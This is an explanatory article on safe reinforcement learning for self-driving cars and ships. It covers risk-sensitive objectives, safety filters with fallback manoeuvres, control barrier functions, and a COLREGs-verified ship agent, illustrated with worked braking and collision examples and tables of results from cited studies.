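Risk-sensitive RL gives more weight to bad outcomes. One common measure, conditional value at risk (CVaR), is the average return over the worst outcomes, such as the worst 5 per cent.

Suppose the ship takes the shortcut on 100 voyages and collides on two of them. It earns 50 points on 98 voyages and loses 50 on each of the other two, for an average of 48. The detour earns 48 on every voyage, so an agent that maximises average reward would rank the two routes equally. But the worst five voyages with the shortcut include both collisions and average only 10 points, compared with 48 for the detour. An agent that maximises CVaR would therefore take the detour.

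If CVaR covers the worst share $\alpha$ of outcomes, the agent accepts the shortcut when

$$p < \frac{\alpha D}{R+C}$$

With $\alpha$ at 5 per cent, the accepted risk drops from 2 per cent to 0.1 per cent. Making $R + C$ 20 times as large would have the same effect on this choice. To lower the risk to one in a million, the agent would have to judge each policy by its worst outcome in 20,000, and it would rarely have enough data to do so reliably.

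### Ranking safety above progress

Ranking the objectives avoids trading safety off against progress. The agent compares its options on safety first and considers progress only when they are equally safe, so saved time cannot compensate for a less safe action.

Two risk estimates are almost never exactly equal. If an agent at a junction estimates the risk of a collision at 0.010 per cent if it waits and 0.011 per cent if it goes, a strict ranking makes it wait. It may wait forever, because waiting will usually seem slightly safer.

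*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues, 2026) deals with this by allowing a tolerance. Its agent ranks safety first, followed by risk, lane keeping, progress and comfort. Safety means avoiding collisions and staying on the road, while risk means keeping enough distance to avoid near misses. For each action, the agent predicts the range of possible returns on each objective. It discards actions that are worse for safety by more than the tolerance, compares the remaining ones on risk, and continues down the list.

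They tested the agent in CARLA at junctions without traffic lights. It had not seen these junctions in training. The results below are for the heaviest traffic, and each is an average over three separately trained agents.

| Method | Collision rate | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum of all objectives | 53.8% | 43.4% |
| Ranked, tolerance 0.4 | 51.2% | 45.5% |
| Ranked, tolerance 0.2 | 35.3% | 63.7% |
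| Ranked using CVaR, tolerance 0.4 | 73.8% | 22.4% |

Ranking reduced collisions by about a third with the smaller tolerance but made hardly any difference with the larger one. The tolerance also brings back some of the trade-off that ranking was meant to remove, because an agent can choose the more dangerous of two actions if the difference in danger is within the tolerance and that action makes more progress.

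The CVaR version did much worse than the ranked version that had the same tolerance but compared the whole range of predicted returns. Abouelazm and colleagues explain that reducing the range to a single number discards information and makes the comparison more sensitive to noise. This result is evidence against using CVaR to rank actions in this way, but it is only weak evidence about agents that simply maximise CVaR.

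### What soft constraints do well

These methods can prevent many collisions, but none of them rules collisions out. In Hu and colleagues' tests, the collision rate was almost four-fifths lower with GTR2L than with ordinary SAC. A manufacturer would want that improvement even if a separate system then checked every action.

Soft constraints are also easy to apply to complicated traffic. The agent can learn from experience with only a signal when something bad happens, so engineers don't need an exact model of how every cyclist and lorry might move. Adding a penalty for passing too close to pedestrians takes a few lines of code, whereas proving that a car will never do so requires assumptions about how pedestrians move. Stooke and colleagues point out that some limits may be impossible to write directly as restrictions on the agent's actions, so the agent has to learn to avoid the hazard.

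For some harms, people want a trade-off. Few passengers would accept a much longer journey to avoid every slightly rough stop. People also accept a small risk of serious harm whenever they drive, so a small risk from a self-driving car isn't unreasonable either.

Knox and colleagues suggest making the trade-off explicit by valuing every outcome in money. In 2020, the US Department of Transportation valued preventing one death at 11.6 million dollars. If a minute of a passenger's time is worth 50 cents, a car using these values would accept a risk of death of up to about one in 23 million to save a minute. Many people might find that acceptable, but an agent would find it very hard to learn the difference between that risk and one ten times as large.

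## How can formal verification keep a learning agent safe?

An agent that only maximises reward may accept some risk of a crash, so a hard constraint has to come from outside the reward. Formal verification can supply one by using a mathematical model of the vehicle and its surroundings to prove that an action can't lead to a collision.

*Guaranteeing Complex Safety Specifications for Autonomous Vehicles via Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, 2024) describes two ways to keep a learning agent safe with formal verification. Engineers can verify the trained policy in advance, but they would have to cover every traffic situation the car might meet and repeat the work after every update to the network. Alternatively, a safety filter, also called a shield, can check each action just before the vehicle carries it out. Thumm and Althoff's robot arm uses such a filter. This approach only requires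 an analysis of the current situation and works regardless of why the network proposed an action.

### Always keeping a way out

A safety filter accepts an action only if a fallback manoeuvre, such as braking to a stop, will still be available afterwards. Checking only that the next step is collision-free isn't enough, because a car that hasn't hit anything yet may already be unable to stop in time.

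The guarantee rests on induction, a form of proof that goes one step at a time:

1. The car starts in a situation where it has a safe fallback manoeuvre.
2. The filter accepts a new action only if every situation it could lead to is safe and has a fallback of its own.
3. If no new action passes the check, the car carries out the fallback it already has.

A car that has a fallback at one step therefore has one at the next step, and so on for as long as it drives. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, write the check as a function $\varphi(s,a)$, which equals 1 if action $a$ is verified as safe in state $s$:

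$$\varphi(s,a) = 1 \;\text{ only if every possible next state } s' \text{ is safe and } \mathbb{A}_\varphi(s') \neq \varnothing$$

Here $\mathbb{A}_\varphi(s')$ is the set of verified actions in the next state, and this set must not be empty. The check may reject some safe actions, but it must never accept an unsafe one.

Suppose a car moving at 15 m/s is 30 metres from a stationary obstacle. It chooses an action every half-second and can brake at 8 m/s², so it needs $v^2/16$ metres to stop from a speed of $v$.

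| Distance left | Proposed action | Travelled in half a second | Needed to stop afterwards | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 m | Accelerate at 2 m/s² | 7.75 m | 16 m | 23.75 m | Allowed |
| 22.25 m | Hold 16 m/s | 8 m | 16 m | 24 m | Blocked |
| 22.25 m | Brake at 4 m/s² | 7.5 m | 12.25 m | 19.75 m | Allowed |

If the car held its speed at the second step, it would not collide within the next half-second, but it would then be 14.25 metres from the obstacle and need 16 metres to stop. Even with full braking, it would hit the obstacle at about 19 kilometres an hour.

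The proof holds however badly the agent drives, so the car would still stop in time even if an untrained network chose its actions at random. But the proof assumes that the car can brake hard enough. On a wet road where it can only brake at 5 m/s², the last action in the table would end in a collision at about 25 kilometres an hour.

### Masking, replacement and projection

When a filter finds an action unsafe, the car still has to act. Krasowski and colleagues group the filtering methods by how they change the agent's choice.

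Action masking removes the unsafe actions before the agent chooses. Suppose that at the second step the agent has a 40 per cent chance of accelerating at 2 m/s², a 40 per cent chance of holding its speed, a 15 per cent chance of braking at 4 m/s² and a 5 per cent chance of braking at 8 m/s². The mask removes the first two options and scales up the others, so the agent brakes gently 75 per cent of the time and hard 25 per cent of the time. It still explores as usual, but only among safe actions. But the filter has to check every option at every step, so masking suits a short list of actions better than continuous steering and braking.

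Action replacement lets the agent propose any action and replaces unsafe proposals with a verified action. The replacement can be the fallback, here braking at 8 m/s², or a random choice from the safe actions. The fallback is practical when there isn't time to work out all the safe actions, because the filter needs only one. But the training data may then contain a lot of emergency braking. Random replacement gives the agent more varied experience, but makes it less likely to do what it has already learned works well.

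Action projection changes the proposal as little as possible:

$$\tilde{a} = \arg\min_{\hat{a}} \;\text{dist}(a, \hat{a}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \varphi(s,\hat{a}) = 1$$

If the agent proposes to hold its speed, projection changes this to braking at about 1.6 m/s², the gentlest braking the filter accepts. This leaves only a centimetre to spare, so the car has to brake at nearly full force from then on. An agent trained with projection gets a lot of experience at the limit of what is safe.

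With replacement and projection, engineers must also decide what the agent should learn from a correction. Suppose the agent proposes to hold its speed and the filter brakes instead. If training credits the proposal with the result of the braking, the agent gets no sign that the proposal was dangerous and may keep making it. Subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever the filter intervenes solves this problem. Training can also record the action the car actually took. This is more accurate, but it suits SAC better than PPO, which is designed to learn from its own policy's choices.

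### Which method learns best?

Krasowski and colleagues compared the three methods on two simulated tasks: balancing a pendulum upright and keeping a drone at a fixed point despite random disturbances. They used five combinations of RL algorithm and action type, and trained each ten times. For each task, all three methods used the same set of safe states, so differences in their results came from how each method changed the agent's actions.

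The filtered agents never broke the safety limits, while the unfiltered agents did so even after their performance had levelled off. On the drone task, replacing unsafe actions with random safe ones earned the highest average reward and needed fewer interventions than projection. Penalizing each intervention improved both replacement and projection, and the filtered agents then did better than the unfiltered average.

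These results are only a rough guide for driving, because neither task has other road users. Masking was also at a disadvantage because it used a simple method that can exclude many safe actions. Krasowski and colleagues devised this method because they knew of no existing one for masking continuous actions. In an earlier driving study that they cite, a masked agent learned slightly faster than one trained with projection.

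### Predicting every position another vehicle could reach

To account for moving traffic, a filter can use set-based prediction, which computes every position another road user or vessel could reach within assumed physical limits. The filter then accepts an action only if the car would stay clear of all those positions during both the action and its fallback manoeuvre.

Suppose the car ahead is moving at 20 m/s, and the filter assumes that it can brake at up to 8 m/s² and accelerate at up to 3 m/s². After one second the car will be between 16 and 21.5 metres further on, a range of 5.5 metres. After two seconds it will be between 24 and 46 metres further on, a range of 22 metres. The range grows with the square of the time, so a filter that predicts two seconds ahead instead of one has to keep clear of four times as much road.

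The same method works for ships. If another vessel holds a speed of 8 metres per second and can turn at up to half a degree per second, it could be up to about 120 metres to either side of its current course after one minute, and up to about 920 metres after three.

A planner doesn't have to treat all these possibilities as equally likely. *SanDRA* (2025) describes a system for cars that checks the safe-distance rule using the most likely movement of the vehicle ahead, and uses set-based prediction to rule out collisions. It goes down a list of proposed actions until one passes. In parallel, it computes a fallback that takes the car to an "invariably safe" state, one that stays safe indefinitely. The proposals come from a language model instead of an RL agent, but this doesn't affect the proof.

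### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function turns safety into a margin, $h$, that must never fall below zero. For the car and the stationary obstacle, the margin is the distance left minus the distance needed to stop:

$$h = d - \frac{v^2}{16}$$

The filter limits how fast this margin can shrink:

$$\dot{h} \ge -\gamma h$$

Here $\dot{h}$ is the rate at which the margin changes, and $\gamma$ is a positive constant. When the margin is large it may shrink quickly, but as it approaches zero the permitted rate also approaches zero. At 15 metres per second, the condition gives these limits:

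| Margin | $\gamma = 1$ | $\gamma = 3$ |
|---|---|---|
| 15.9 m (the starting position) | Accelerate at 0.5 m/s² at most | No practical limit |
| 4 m | Brake at 5.9 m/s² or more | Brake at 1.6 m/s² or more |
| 0 m | Brake at 8 m/s² | Brake at 8 m/s² |

A small $\gamma$ makes the car slow down early, while a large one lets it get closer before it brakes hard. Either way, the condition sets a simple limit on the car's acceleration, so a computer can quickly find the nearest permitted action. Finding a suitable function $h$ is harder, especially with moving obstacles.

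Wang (2022), in *Ensuring Safety of Learning-Based Motion Planners Using Control Barrier Functions*, did this for highway driving. The filter corrects the steering and acceleration that an RL agent proposes. It limits the distance to the vehicles ahead and behind, the car's position in its lane, its speed and the grip of its tyres. The safe distance to the vehicle ahead allows for that vehicle braking as hard as it can:

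$$s_{\text{safe}} = \frac{v^2}{2b} - \frac{v_{\text{lead}}^2}{2b}$$

Wang assumes that both cars can brake at the same rate, $b$, and that the automated car reacts instantly. If $b$ is 8 m/s², a car travelling at 30 m/s has to stay at least 17.2 metres behind one travelling at 25 m/s.

Wang tested the filter on recorded traffic from German highways and in a traffic simulator. The filtered agent caused no accidents while learning, and it reached its goal as often as an agent without a filter.

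### Predictive safety filters

A predictive safety filter uses model predictive control to check the agent's proposed action, instead of relying on a margin worked out in advance. It looks for a sequence of actions that starts with the proposed one, obeys every limit and ends in a terminal set, a group of states where a simple controller can keep the vehicle safe indefinitely. If no such sequence exists, the filter picks the action closest to the proposal that can start one. If it can't find any, the vehicle follows the rest of the last sequence that passed.

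Suppose a ship is heading straight for a shore 1,000 metres away at 8 metres per second. It can turn at half a degree per second, so its tightest turn has a radius of about 917 metres. The terminal set could be all courses parallel to the shore. If the agent proposes to continue for ten seconds, the filter allows it, because the ship will still have 920 metres ahead, just enough for the turn if we ignore the ship's size and sideways drift. If the agent then proposes another ten seconds, the filter blocks it and the ship starts to turn. A check covering only the next minute would not detect the danger at this point, because the shore is nearly two minutes away.

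Other vessels make this harder, because water that is safe now may not be safe when the ship reaches it. Krasowski and colleagues say they know of no straightforward way to include moving obstacles in this kind of filter while keeping the proof valid.

### Filters for lane changes and city streets

Krasowski's thesis includes verified agents for highway lane changes and city driving, and both use action masking. The lane-changing agent makes high-level decisions, which the filter checks using set-based prediction. A separate planner then computes the car's path. Wang, who also worked on the lane-changing agent, points out that the list of high-level actions limits what the car can do, and designed the barrier-function filter partly to remove that limit.

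The city agent uses invariably safe braking sets, which contain the combinations of position and speed from which the car can always brake safely. In the stationary-obstacle example, the set contains every combination with a remaining distance of at least $v^2/16$. Across the thesis, Krasowski reports that verified agents usually learned at least as fast as agents that learned about safety only through the reward.

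A filter can also be a few hand-written rules without a safety proof. In *Weakly Supervised Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Highway Driving via Virtual Safety Cages*, Kuutti, Bowden and Fallah (2021) set a minimum level of braking based on the time the car would take to cover the gap to the vehicle ahead and the time until the two would collide if neither changed speed. For instance, a gap of 1.2 seconds requires at least 40 per cent of full braking. If the agent brakes harder than the minimum, the filter leaves its command unchanged.

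Kuutti and colleagues report that these rules prevented the collisions that would normally happen in training. Agents trained with the rules also drove more safely even after the researchers switched the rules off. A small network that had failed to learn to drive by RL alone learned to drive without collisions when trained with the rules.

But the rules use the same time limits whatever the road surface. When a car travelling at 30 metres per second approaches a stationary obstacle, they don't require any braking until the obstacle is 75 metres away. On the most slippery road in the simulations, the car would need about 115 metres to stop. A verified filter that accounted for how slippery the road was would have made the car brake earlier.

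### A small car that learned without crashing

In *Bypassing the Simulation-to-reality Gap*, Evans, Betz and colleagues (2023) used a filter to train an agent on a physical car without training it in simulation first. The car is a tenth the size of a racing car and drives at a constant 2 metres per second around a track small enough to fit indoors. The agent controls only the steering.

The researchers computed the safe states in advance from a map of the track. They divided the map into squares 2.5 centimetres wide, with 41 possible headings for the car in each, and first treated every state on the track as safe. A program then removed each state from which every steering command led off the track. Removing those states left others without a safe command, so the program repeated the process until there were no more states to remove. The remaining states form a set called the viability kernel.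 From every state in it, at least one steering command keeps the car in the kernel.

Ten times a second, the filter predicts where the agent's steering command will take the car. If the predicted state is outside the kernel, a conventional controller steers towards the middle of the track instead. The agent's only reward signal is a penalty of 1 point for each intervention.

At first the car swerved from side to side, and the filter corrected it constantly. After two laps, or about 800 decisions, the agent rarely proposed an unsafe command. The car never crashed during training, which took around ten minutes, including stops for the onboard computer to update the network.

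Evans and colleagues then removed the filter and compared the agent with one trained for 30,000 steps in simulation:

| Test on the physical car | Trained in simulation | Trained on the car |
|---|---|---|
| Training track, lap time | 35.5 s | 32.5 s |
| Training track, average steering angle | 12.6° | 3.4° |
| New track, lap time | 12.8 s | 10.1 s |
| New track, average steering angle | 17.8° | 5.2° |

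The agent trained on the car drove faster laps because it swerved less and so took a shorter path. Some of this difference may come from the rewards, since the other agent earned points for progress and lost them for crashing. The result still shows that a filter can let an agent learn from real physics.

The guarantee depends on the filter, though, and doesn't cover the trained policy alone. In a separate simulated test on a copy of the Monaco racing circuit, agents trained with the filter completed 95 per cent of laps after it was removed, compared with 70 per cent for agents trained without it. The proof also has a gap. The kernel shows that some safe steering command exists, but the filter uses whatever command the centre-line controller gives, and Evans and colleagues don't describe a check on that command.

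### What if the sensors are wrong?

*Safe Reinforcement Learning on Autonomous Vehicles* argues that such guarantees rely on idealised models, which don't easily handle the randomness and complexity of real systems. Perception is one example, because most filters assume the positions of other vehicles are known.

If engineers know how large the sensor error can be, the filter can allow for it. In the braking example, suppose the measured distance of 22.25 metres could be wrong by up to 3 metres. The filter must then use 19.25 metres. It would reject braking at 4 m/s², which needs 19.75 metres, and require about 4.5 m/s². Less accurate sensors therefore make the car brake earlier and harder, though it usually doesn't need to.

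The filter can also allow for what the sensors can't detect, by assuming there may be a stationary obstacle just beyond their range. Huang and colleagues' camera-based map reached only about 20 metres. With that map, good brakes and a half-second between decisions, the car could drive at no more than about 52 kilometres an hour, or about 43 on a wet road.

Neither margin helps if a pedestrian is in plain view of the camera and the system doesn't detect them. The filter would then verify a path through the pedestrian as safe. Engineers can reduce this risk by combining cameras with radar or lidar, but they can't prove that the combination will never miss anyone.

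### What if other drivers don't keep to the assumed limits?

Suppose the car in Wang's example keeps its required 17.2 metres, but the vehicle ahead has better brakes than assumed and slows at 10 m/s² instead of 8. The safe distance would have been 25 metres. The automated car hits the vehicle ahead about 2.3 seconds later, at a relative speed of about 35 kilometres an hour.

Engineers can choose more cautious limits, or compare the limits with recordings of real traffic and widen them if any recorded vehicle exceeds them. But a vehicle could still behave in a way that nobody has recorded yet.

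Some collisions are also unavoidable whatever limits the filter uses. If a driver swerves into the side of a car that is boxed in by traffic, the boxed-in car may be unable to escape. Researchers therefore often prove a weaker property called legal safety, meaning the automated vehicle won't cause a collision as long as others obey the traffic rules. A related property, passive safety, requires only that the machine stop before any contact, as with Thumm and Althoff's robot arm.

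Wang's filter guarantees legal safety, but if another car cuts in illegally, there may be no action that keeps every required distance. The filter then relaxes its limits and tries to restore the distances as soon as possible, starting by letting the vehicle behind get closer than it normally should. This is sensible driving, but until the distances are restored, there is no proof that the car will avoid a collision.

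Yan, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving*, measured how much such behaviour matters. Their agent chooses whether to speed up, slow down, hold its speed or change lane. A table based on safe distances lists which of these actions are allowed, and if the agent's first choice isn't on the list, further networks propose alternatives. The researchers compared this agent with SR-RL, a version of an earlier lane-changing method that tries actions in order of estimated value and takes the first that passes a safety check. In some tests, the researchers made nearby cars force their way into the agent's lane.

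| Scenario | SR-RL, ordinary traffic | SR-RL, forced lane changes | Yan and colleagues, ordinary traffic | Yan and colleagues, forced lane changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-lane highway | 100% | 38.0% | 100% | 92.9% |
| Joining the highway | 100% | 89.7% | 100% | 95.4% |
| Leaving the highway | 99.7% | 66.6% | 100% | 92.7% |

The figures are the percentage of test episodes without a collision. SR-RL had no collisions on the two-lane highway until other cars stopped behaving as its check assumed. The newer agent did much better, but on a highway with more lanes, it still collided in 13.4 per cent of episodes with forced lane changes. Yan and colleagues conclude that their method maintains "collision-free behavior during both training and deployment", but this was true only in their tests with ordinary traffic.

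Their table of allowed actions shows where the induction fails. If the vehicles ahead and behind are both too close and a lane change would be unsafe, the table lists holding the current speed as the safe action. It does so because the agent needs some action to take, but nothing proves that holding speed will avoid a collision.

The simulation was also easier than a real highway in some respects. The agent received the exact position of every vehicle, and its top speed was 10 metres per second (36 kilometres per hour).

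### Estimating the limits from data

If engineers don't know the limits, they can estimate them, but this introduces error. After 100 trials without a failure, the best single estimate of the risk is zero, but the true risk could still be about 3 per cent, as in the ship and robot-arm tests. After 20,000 such trials, the upper limit of a standard 95 per cent confidence interval is only about 0.02 per cent.

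*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) presents a filter built from such intervals. The filter uses the worst probabilities consistent with the data and gives the agent a budget for the total risk of breaking a safety rule, so a riskier action leaves less for later. The agent may choose any mixture of actions that stays within the budget, and the filter becomes less restrictive as more data arrive.

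They tested this on a media-streaming task, a grid with bombs and a version of Pac-Man, with between 10 and 20,000 samples for each action in each state. Their robust filter met the required level of safety throughout. A filter built from single best estimates often earned high rewards but frequently fell short of the required safety when it had little or moderate data. With very few samples, they sometimes could not construct the robust filter because no policy was safe under the worst case.

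This guarantee is weaker than the one in the braking example. It limits the probability of breaking a rule, and the limit holds only with a stated confidence, here 95 per cent. It also requires samples of every action in every state that matters for safety. Collecting these samples on a road would involve taking dangerous actions. If the samples came from a simulator instead, the guarantee would apply only to the simulator.

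### Does the filter make the car too cautious?

A filter that accounts for every possibility may leave the agent almost no actions to choose from. Krasowski warns that at a city junction, a badly designed safety requirement can leave standing still as the only action the filter can verify.

For example, suppose a car needs four seconds to cross a road, and another car is 70 metres away, approaching at the speed limit of 50 kilometres an hour. If the other driver keeps to the limit, the approaching car will travel 56 metres in that time and the crossing is safe. If the filter assumes the other driver might accelerate at 3 m/s² throughout, it has to allow for 80 metres, and the crossing car must wait, possibly for a very long time on a busy road.

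The usual answer is to assume that other drivers obey the speed limit, which lets the car go but leaves it exposed to anyone who speeds. A middle option is to allow for drivers who exceed the limit by 20 per cent. At 60 kilometres an hour, the other car would travel about 67 metres, so the filter could still approve the crossing, but only narrowly.

Frequent checks also reduce unnecessary caution. The fallback must be safe against everything the other vehicles could do, but the car rarely has to carry it out, because half a second later the filter can use the vehicles' new positions to approve a new action. Wang's filtered agent reached its goal as often as the unfiltered one, which suggests that the added caution hinders driving little on highways, where traffic moves in the same direction, though city junctions are a harder test.

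### Can the filter finish its calculations in time?

Some methods do most of their computation in advance, but the amount grows very quickly with the number of variables needed to describe the system. Evans and colleagues' grid has 1,600 squares per square metre and 41 headings for each square, so a 50-square-metre track has about 3.3 million states. Adding a second car that could be anywhere on the track, facing any way, would raise this to about 11 trillion. According to Krasowski and colleagues, one exact method of computing safe states, Hamilton-Jacobi reachability analysis, becomes impractical when more than four numbers are needed to describe the system. A single car's position, heading and speed already require four, since position takes two.

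Set-based methods scale better because they use simple shapes to enclose all possible positions instead of calculating each one. The filter can also use a simpler model of the vehicle, as long as the model covers everything the real vehicle might do. Both shortcuts include positions that no vehicle could reach, so they make the filter more cautious.

A calculation that finishes late isn't necessarily dangerous, because the car can follow its already verified fallback until the filter approves a new action. But if this happens often, passengers will feel the car brake for no visible reason, and drivers behind may not expect it.

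### Does the filter know all the rules?

A filter enforces only the requirements it is given. If the only requirement were to avoid collisions, the filter would let a car stop on a railway crossing as long as no train was within sensor range. Stopping, the standard fallback, may be safe in a quiet street but not in the fast lane of a motorway.

Engineers can add traffic rules, but they have to make them exact first. One of Wang's requirements is that a car must recover its safe distance "in a timely manner" after another vehicle cuts in. Engineers must replace that phrase with a number of seconds before a filter can enforce it. Researchers often write such rules in temporal logic, a formal language for stating what must happen and when. For example, a rule might require the car to restore its safe distance within three seconds of every cut-in.

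Longer rules are harder to check. In one early shielding method that Krasowski and colleagues describe, the computation grows exponentially with the length of the logical formula. Rules can also conflict, for instance when a car can't keep a safe distance from both the vehicle ahead and the vehicle behind. Someone has to decide which rule takes priority, and a proof can't show whether that choice is right.

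The rules for ships are particularly demanding because they require a vessel to avoid collisions and also specify how it should do so. Krasowski and Althoff's ship agent has to follow these rules even while it is learning.

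## Can a ship agent learn without breaking the collision rules?

A ship agent can learn without breaking the collision rules (COLREGs) if a filter removes every action that would break them, but so far researchers have shown this only in simulated encounters with one other vessel. Krasowski and Althoff trained three kinds of agent on the same task. The baseline agent got no information about the rules, the rule-penalty agent lost reward for positions that tend to break them, and the verified agent could choose only actions that passed a check against them.

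### Writing the rules as formulas

Krasowski and Althoff use temporal logic to turn the COLREGs' call for early and substantial action into numbers. With their settings, the rule for giving way to a crossing vessel is roughly

$$\mathbf{G}\Big(\text{crossing} \Rightarrow \mathbf{F}_{[0,130]}(\text{turn}) \wedge \mathbf{F}_{[60,200]}(\text{clear})\Big)$$

Here $\mathbf{G}$ means "at every moment" and $\mathbf{F}$ means "at some moment in the given interval", measured in seconds. Two vessels are on a collision course if, at their present courses and speeds, they would come within about two ship lengths of each other in the next 420 seconds. If another vessel is crossing from starboard and the two will stay on a collision course for at least a minute, the ship must turn at least 20 degrees to starboard within 130 seconds. The vessels must also be off their collision course at some point between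 60 and 200 seconds after the encounter begins.

The head-on rule has the same form, and the overtaking rule allows a turn to either side. A stand-on vessel must not turn by 10 degrees or more. Another rule requires an emergency manoeuvre when a collision becomes likely.

The emergency rule has the highest priority, the three give-way rules share the next level, and the stand-on rule comes last. So if the other vessel changes course and the ship now has to give way, the ship stops holding its course and gives way.

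### Keeping track of the encounter

The filter determines which rule applies using a statechart, a diagram of possible situations and the conditions for moving between them. The statechart has one state in which no rule applies, one for each of the four roles (crossing, head-on, overtaking and standing on) and one for emergencies. Krasowski and Althoff prove that no two of the four roles can apply to the same pair of vessels at once. Once the ship has started to give way under one rule, no other give-way rule can take effect until the vessels are no longer on a collision course, so the ship doesn't abandon one manoeuvre halfway for another.

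Suppose the ship is heading north at 5 metres per second and another vessel is approaching from starboard, heading west at the same speed. Both are 175 metres long and equally far from the point where their courses cross. At 2,500 metres from that point, no rule applies and the agent can steer freely. At about 2,100 metres, the ships are 420 seconds from colliding and the statechart moves to the crossing state.

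### Searching for a manoeuvre

The filter now looks for turns to starboard that satisfy the crossing rule. It considers only turns that reach 20 degrees within 40 seconds, so the other crew can see that the ship is giving way. It then checks that the two vessels don't touch during the turn and are no longer on a collision course when it ends.

If the ship keeps its speed, two of the available turning rates give these results:

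| Turning rate | Turn after 40 seconds | Closest approach if the ship then holds its course |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7° per second | 27.5° | About 670 m |
| 1.0° per second | 41° | About 990 m |

Both turns take the ship behind the other vessel with enough room, so both pass the filter's check. In a tighter encounter, the filter would add 40-second stages in which the ship either keeps turning or straightens out while holding or increasing its speed. The search ends at the shortest length that works, or at 200 seconds if none does.

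The filter predicts that the other vessel will hold its course and speed, as a stand-on vessel should, and adds a safety margin to the vessel's size. If the filter had to allow for every movement the vessel could make over several minutes, it would seldom find an acceptable manoeuvre.

The agent can now choose only from the verified turns. Its full list combines seven accelerations with seven turning rates, which makes 49 actions, but Krasowski and Althoff's total of 49 also includes an emergency action. After 40 seconds the ship is clear, and the agent can choose freely again. If it immediately turned back towards its goal and onto a collision course, the crossing rule would apply again.

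### When the other vessel doesn't give way

A second check, which uses set-based prediction, runs throughout. It assumes that the other vessel can accelerate in any direction at up to 0.045 m/s², so within three minutes it could be up to about 730 metres from where its present course would take it. If the ship could meet the other vessel anywhere in that area by holding its own course, the statechart moves to the emergency state.

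In the example, the gentler turn would later cause an emergency because it leaves only 670 metres between the ships, and 730 are needed. The sharper turn leaves just enough room, even allowing for the ships' length. The agent loses half a point whenever it has to use the emergency controller, so it can learn to leave more room.

Now suppose the other vessel comes from port instead. The ship has to stand on, and the only action left is to hold course and speed. If the other vessel fails to give way, the emergency controller takes over about five minutes before the collision, while the vessels are still roughly 2 kilometres apart. It does one of three things:

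- If the other vessel is ahead and coming towards the ship, it turns the ship 90 degrees.
- If the other vessel is almost astern and a short burst of speed would certainly resolve the danger, it accelerates.
- Otherwise, it steers for a point behind the other vessel's stern.

The controller keeps control until the other vessel is behind the ship, moving away and more than 350 metres off.

### How the three agents compared

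Krasowski and Althoff built 2,000 encounters, using 1,400 for training and 600 for tests. Each begins with the vessels about 2 to 3.5 kilometres from their closest approach and moving at 3 to 7 metres per second. The ship must reach an area only 60 metres wide, about 4.5 kilometres from where it starts. They trained ten agents of each kind with PPO for 3 million steps, each from a different random starting point. They also tested the baseline and rule-penalty agents with the filter switched on only after training.

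| Agent | When the filter was on | Goals reached | Collisions | Rule violations per episode | Time under emergency control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Never | 86.8% | 3.13% | 2.65 | – |
| Rule penalty | Never | 90.7% | 2.85% | 2.24 | – |
| Baseline | Tests only | 44.0% | 0% | 0 | 10.1% |
| Rule penalty | Tests only | 47.6% | 0% | 0 | 10.0% |
| Verified | Training and tests | 86.3% | 0% | 0 | 6.2% |

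In testing, the verified agents reached the goal almost as often as the baseline agents, with no collisions or rule violations. They also had none in training, over at least 176,000 episodes in total. Their test episodes lasted 647 seconds on average, 19 per cent longer than the rule-penalty agents' 544 seconds. Krasowski treats lower efficiency as a normal consequence of a hard guarantee, since a vehicle often has to slow down or wait to be certain of staying clear.

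The rule penalty made little difference to safety. Assuming each agent ran every test encounter once, the baseline agents collided about 188 times in 6,000 runs and the rule-penalty agents about 171 times, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Rule violations fell by 15 per cent, but this figure is hard to interpret because the count adds one for every ten-second step in which a stand-on vessel breaks its duty, but only one for a whole encounter in which the ship fails to give way.

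The comparison shows that the agent didn't learn the rules from this penalty, but a penalty designed for large ships might have worked better. Krasowski and Althoff took theirs from Meyer and colleagues, who had set its constants for a small model ship. The vessels in their study are also fast enough to trigger the formula's strange results at high approach speeds.

### Why adding the filter later worked badly

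Switching the filter on after training prevented every collision but roughly halved the number of goals reached. Krasowski and Althoff think the likely cause is distribution shift. An agent trained without the filter has mostly learned to sail a fairly direct route. The filter makes it turn away by 27 or 41 degrees, or hands control to the emergency controller, and then returns control in a place the agent has seldom been, so it has had little practice at reaching a 60-metre-wide goal from there.

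The verified agents had experienced these interruptions throughout training and could learn both to recover from them and to avoid them. Learning to avoid them probably explains why these agents spent less time under emergency control. The agents that got the filter later had never lost reward for causing an emergency.

The results from recorded traffic fit this explanation. Krasowski and Althoff also tested the agents in the 49 critical encounters they had found in US ship-tracking data, replacing one of the two vessels with the agent's ship. In each encounter, the two vessels had crossed paths and come within 5 kilometres of each other.

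| Agent | Goals reached without the filter | Goals reached with the filter | Time under emergency control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 83.1% | 78.3% | 2.4% |
| Rule penalty | 84.7% | 82.4% | 1.8% |
| Verified | – | 78.2% | 3.0% |

The filter intervened much less often in these encounters, and adding it only after training lowered the agents' goal-reaching rate by just a few percentage points. With the filter on, the other two kinds of agent showed no statistically significant difference from the verified agents in how often they reached the goal. Training with the filter therefore seems to matter mainly when the filter will intervene often.

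The recorded encounters provide little evidence about whether the filter reduces collisions. Without it, the baseline and rule-penalty agents each collided in 0.41 per cent of runs, which is two collisions each in 490 runs if every agent sailed every encounter. With the filter there were no collisions, but a drop from two to zero could be due to chance.

### What the proof covers

Krasowski and Althoff prove that every action the filter allows complies with their formal version of the rules. Their proof does not rule out collisions, although none occurred in their tests.

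The gap comes from the emergency rule. The COLREGs require a vessel in danger to act to avoid a collision, but they don't specify which manoeuvre carries the least risk. Krasowski and Althoff therefore had no precise requirement to verify, and wrote a controller that seemed sensible. Their formal rules define an emergency manoeuvre as whatever this controller does, so the ship obeys the emergency rule even if the manoeuvre fails to prevent a collision.

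A car's filter can usually fall back on braking to a stop, but another ship can still hit a ship that has stopped. The ship's emergency controller is a backup, but it lacks the proof that the filters for cars rely on.

The proof also does not show that the filter will always find a permitted action. It could search for 200 seconds' worth of manoeuvres and find none that passes. Krasowski and Althoff say they had to tune the rules' settings by hand to avoid this. They leave it to future work to prove that the rules can always be satisfied.

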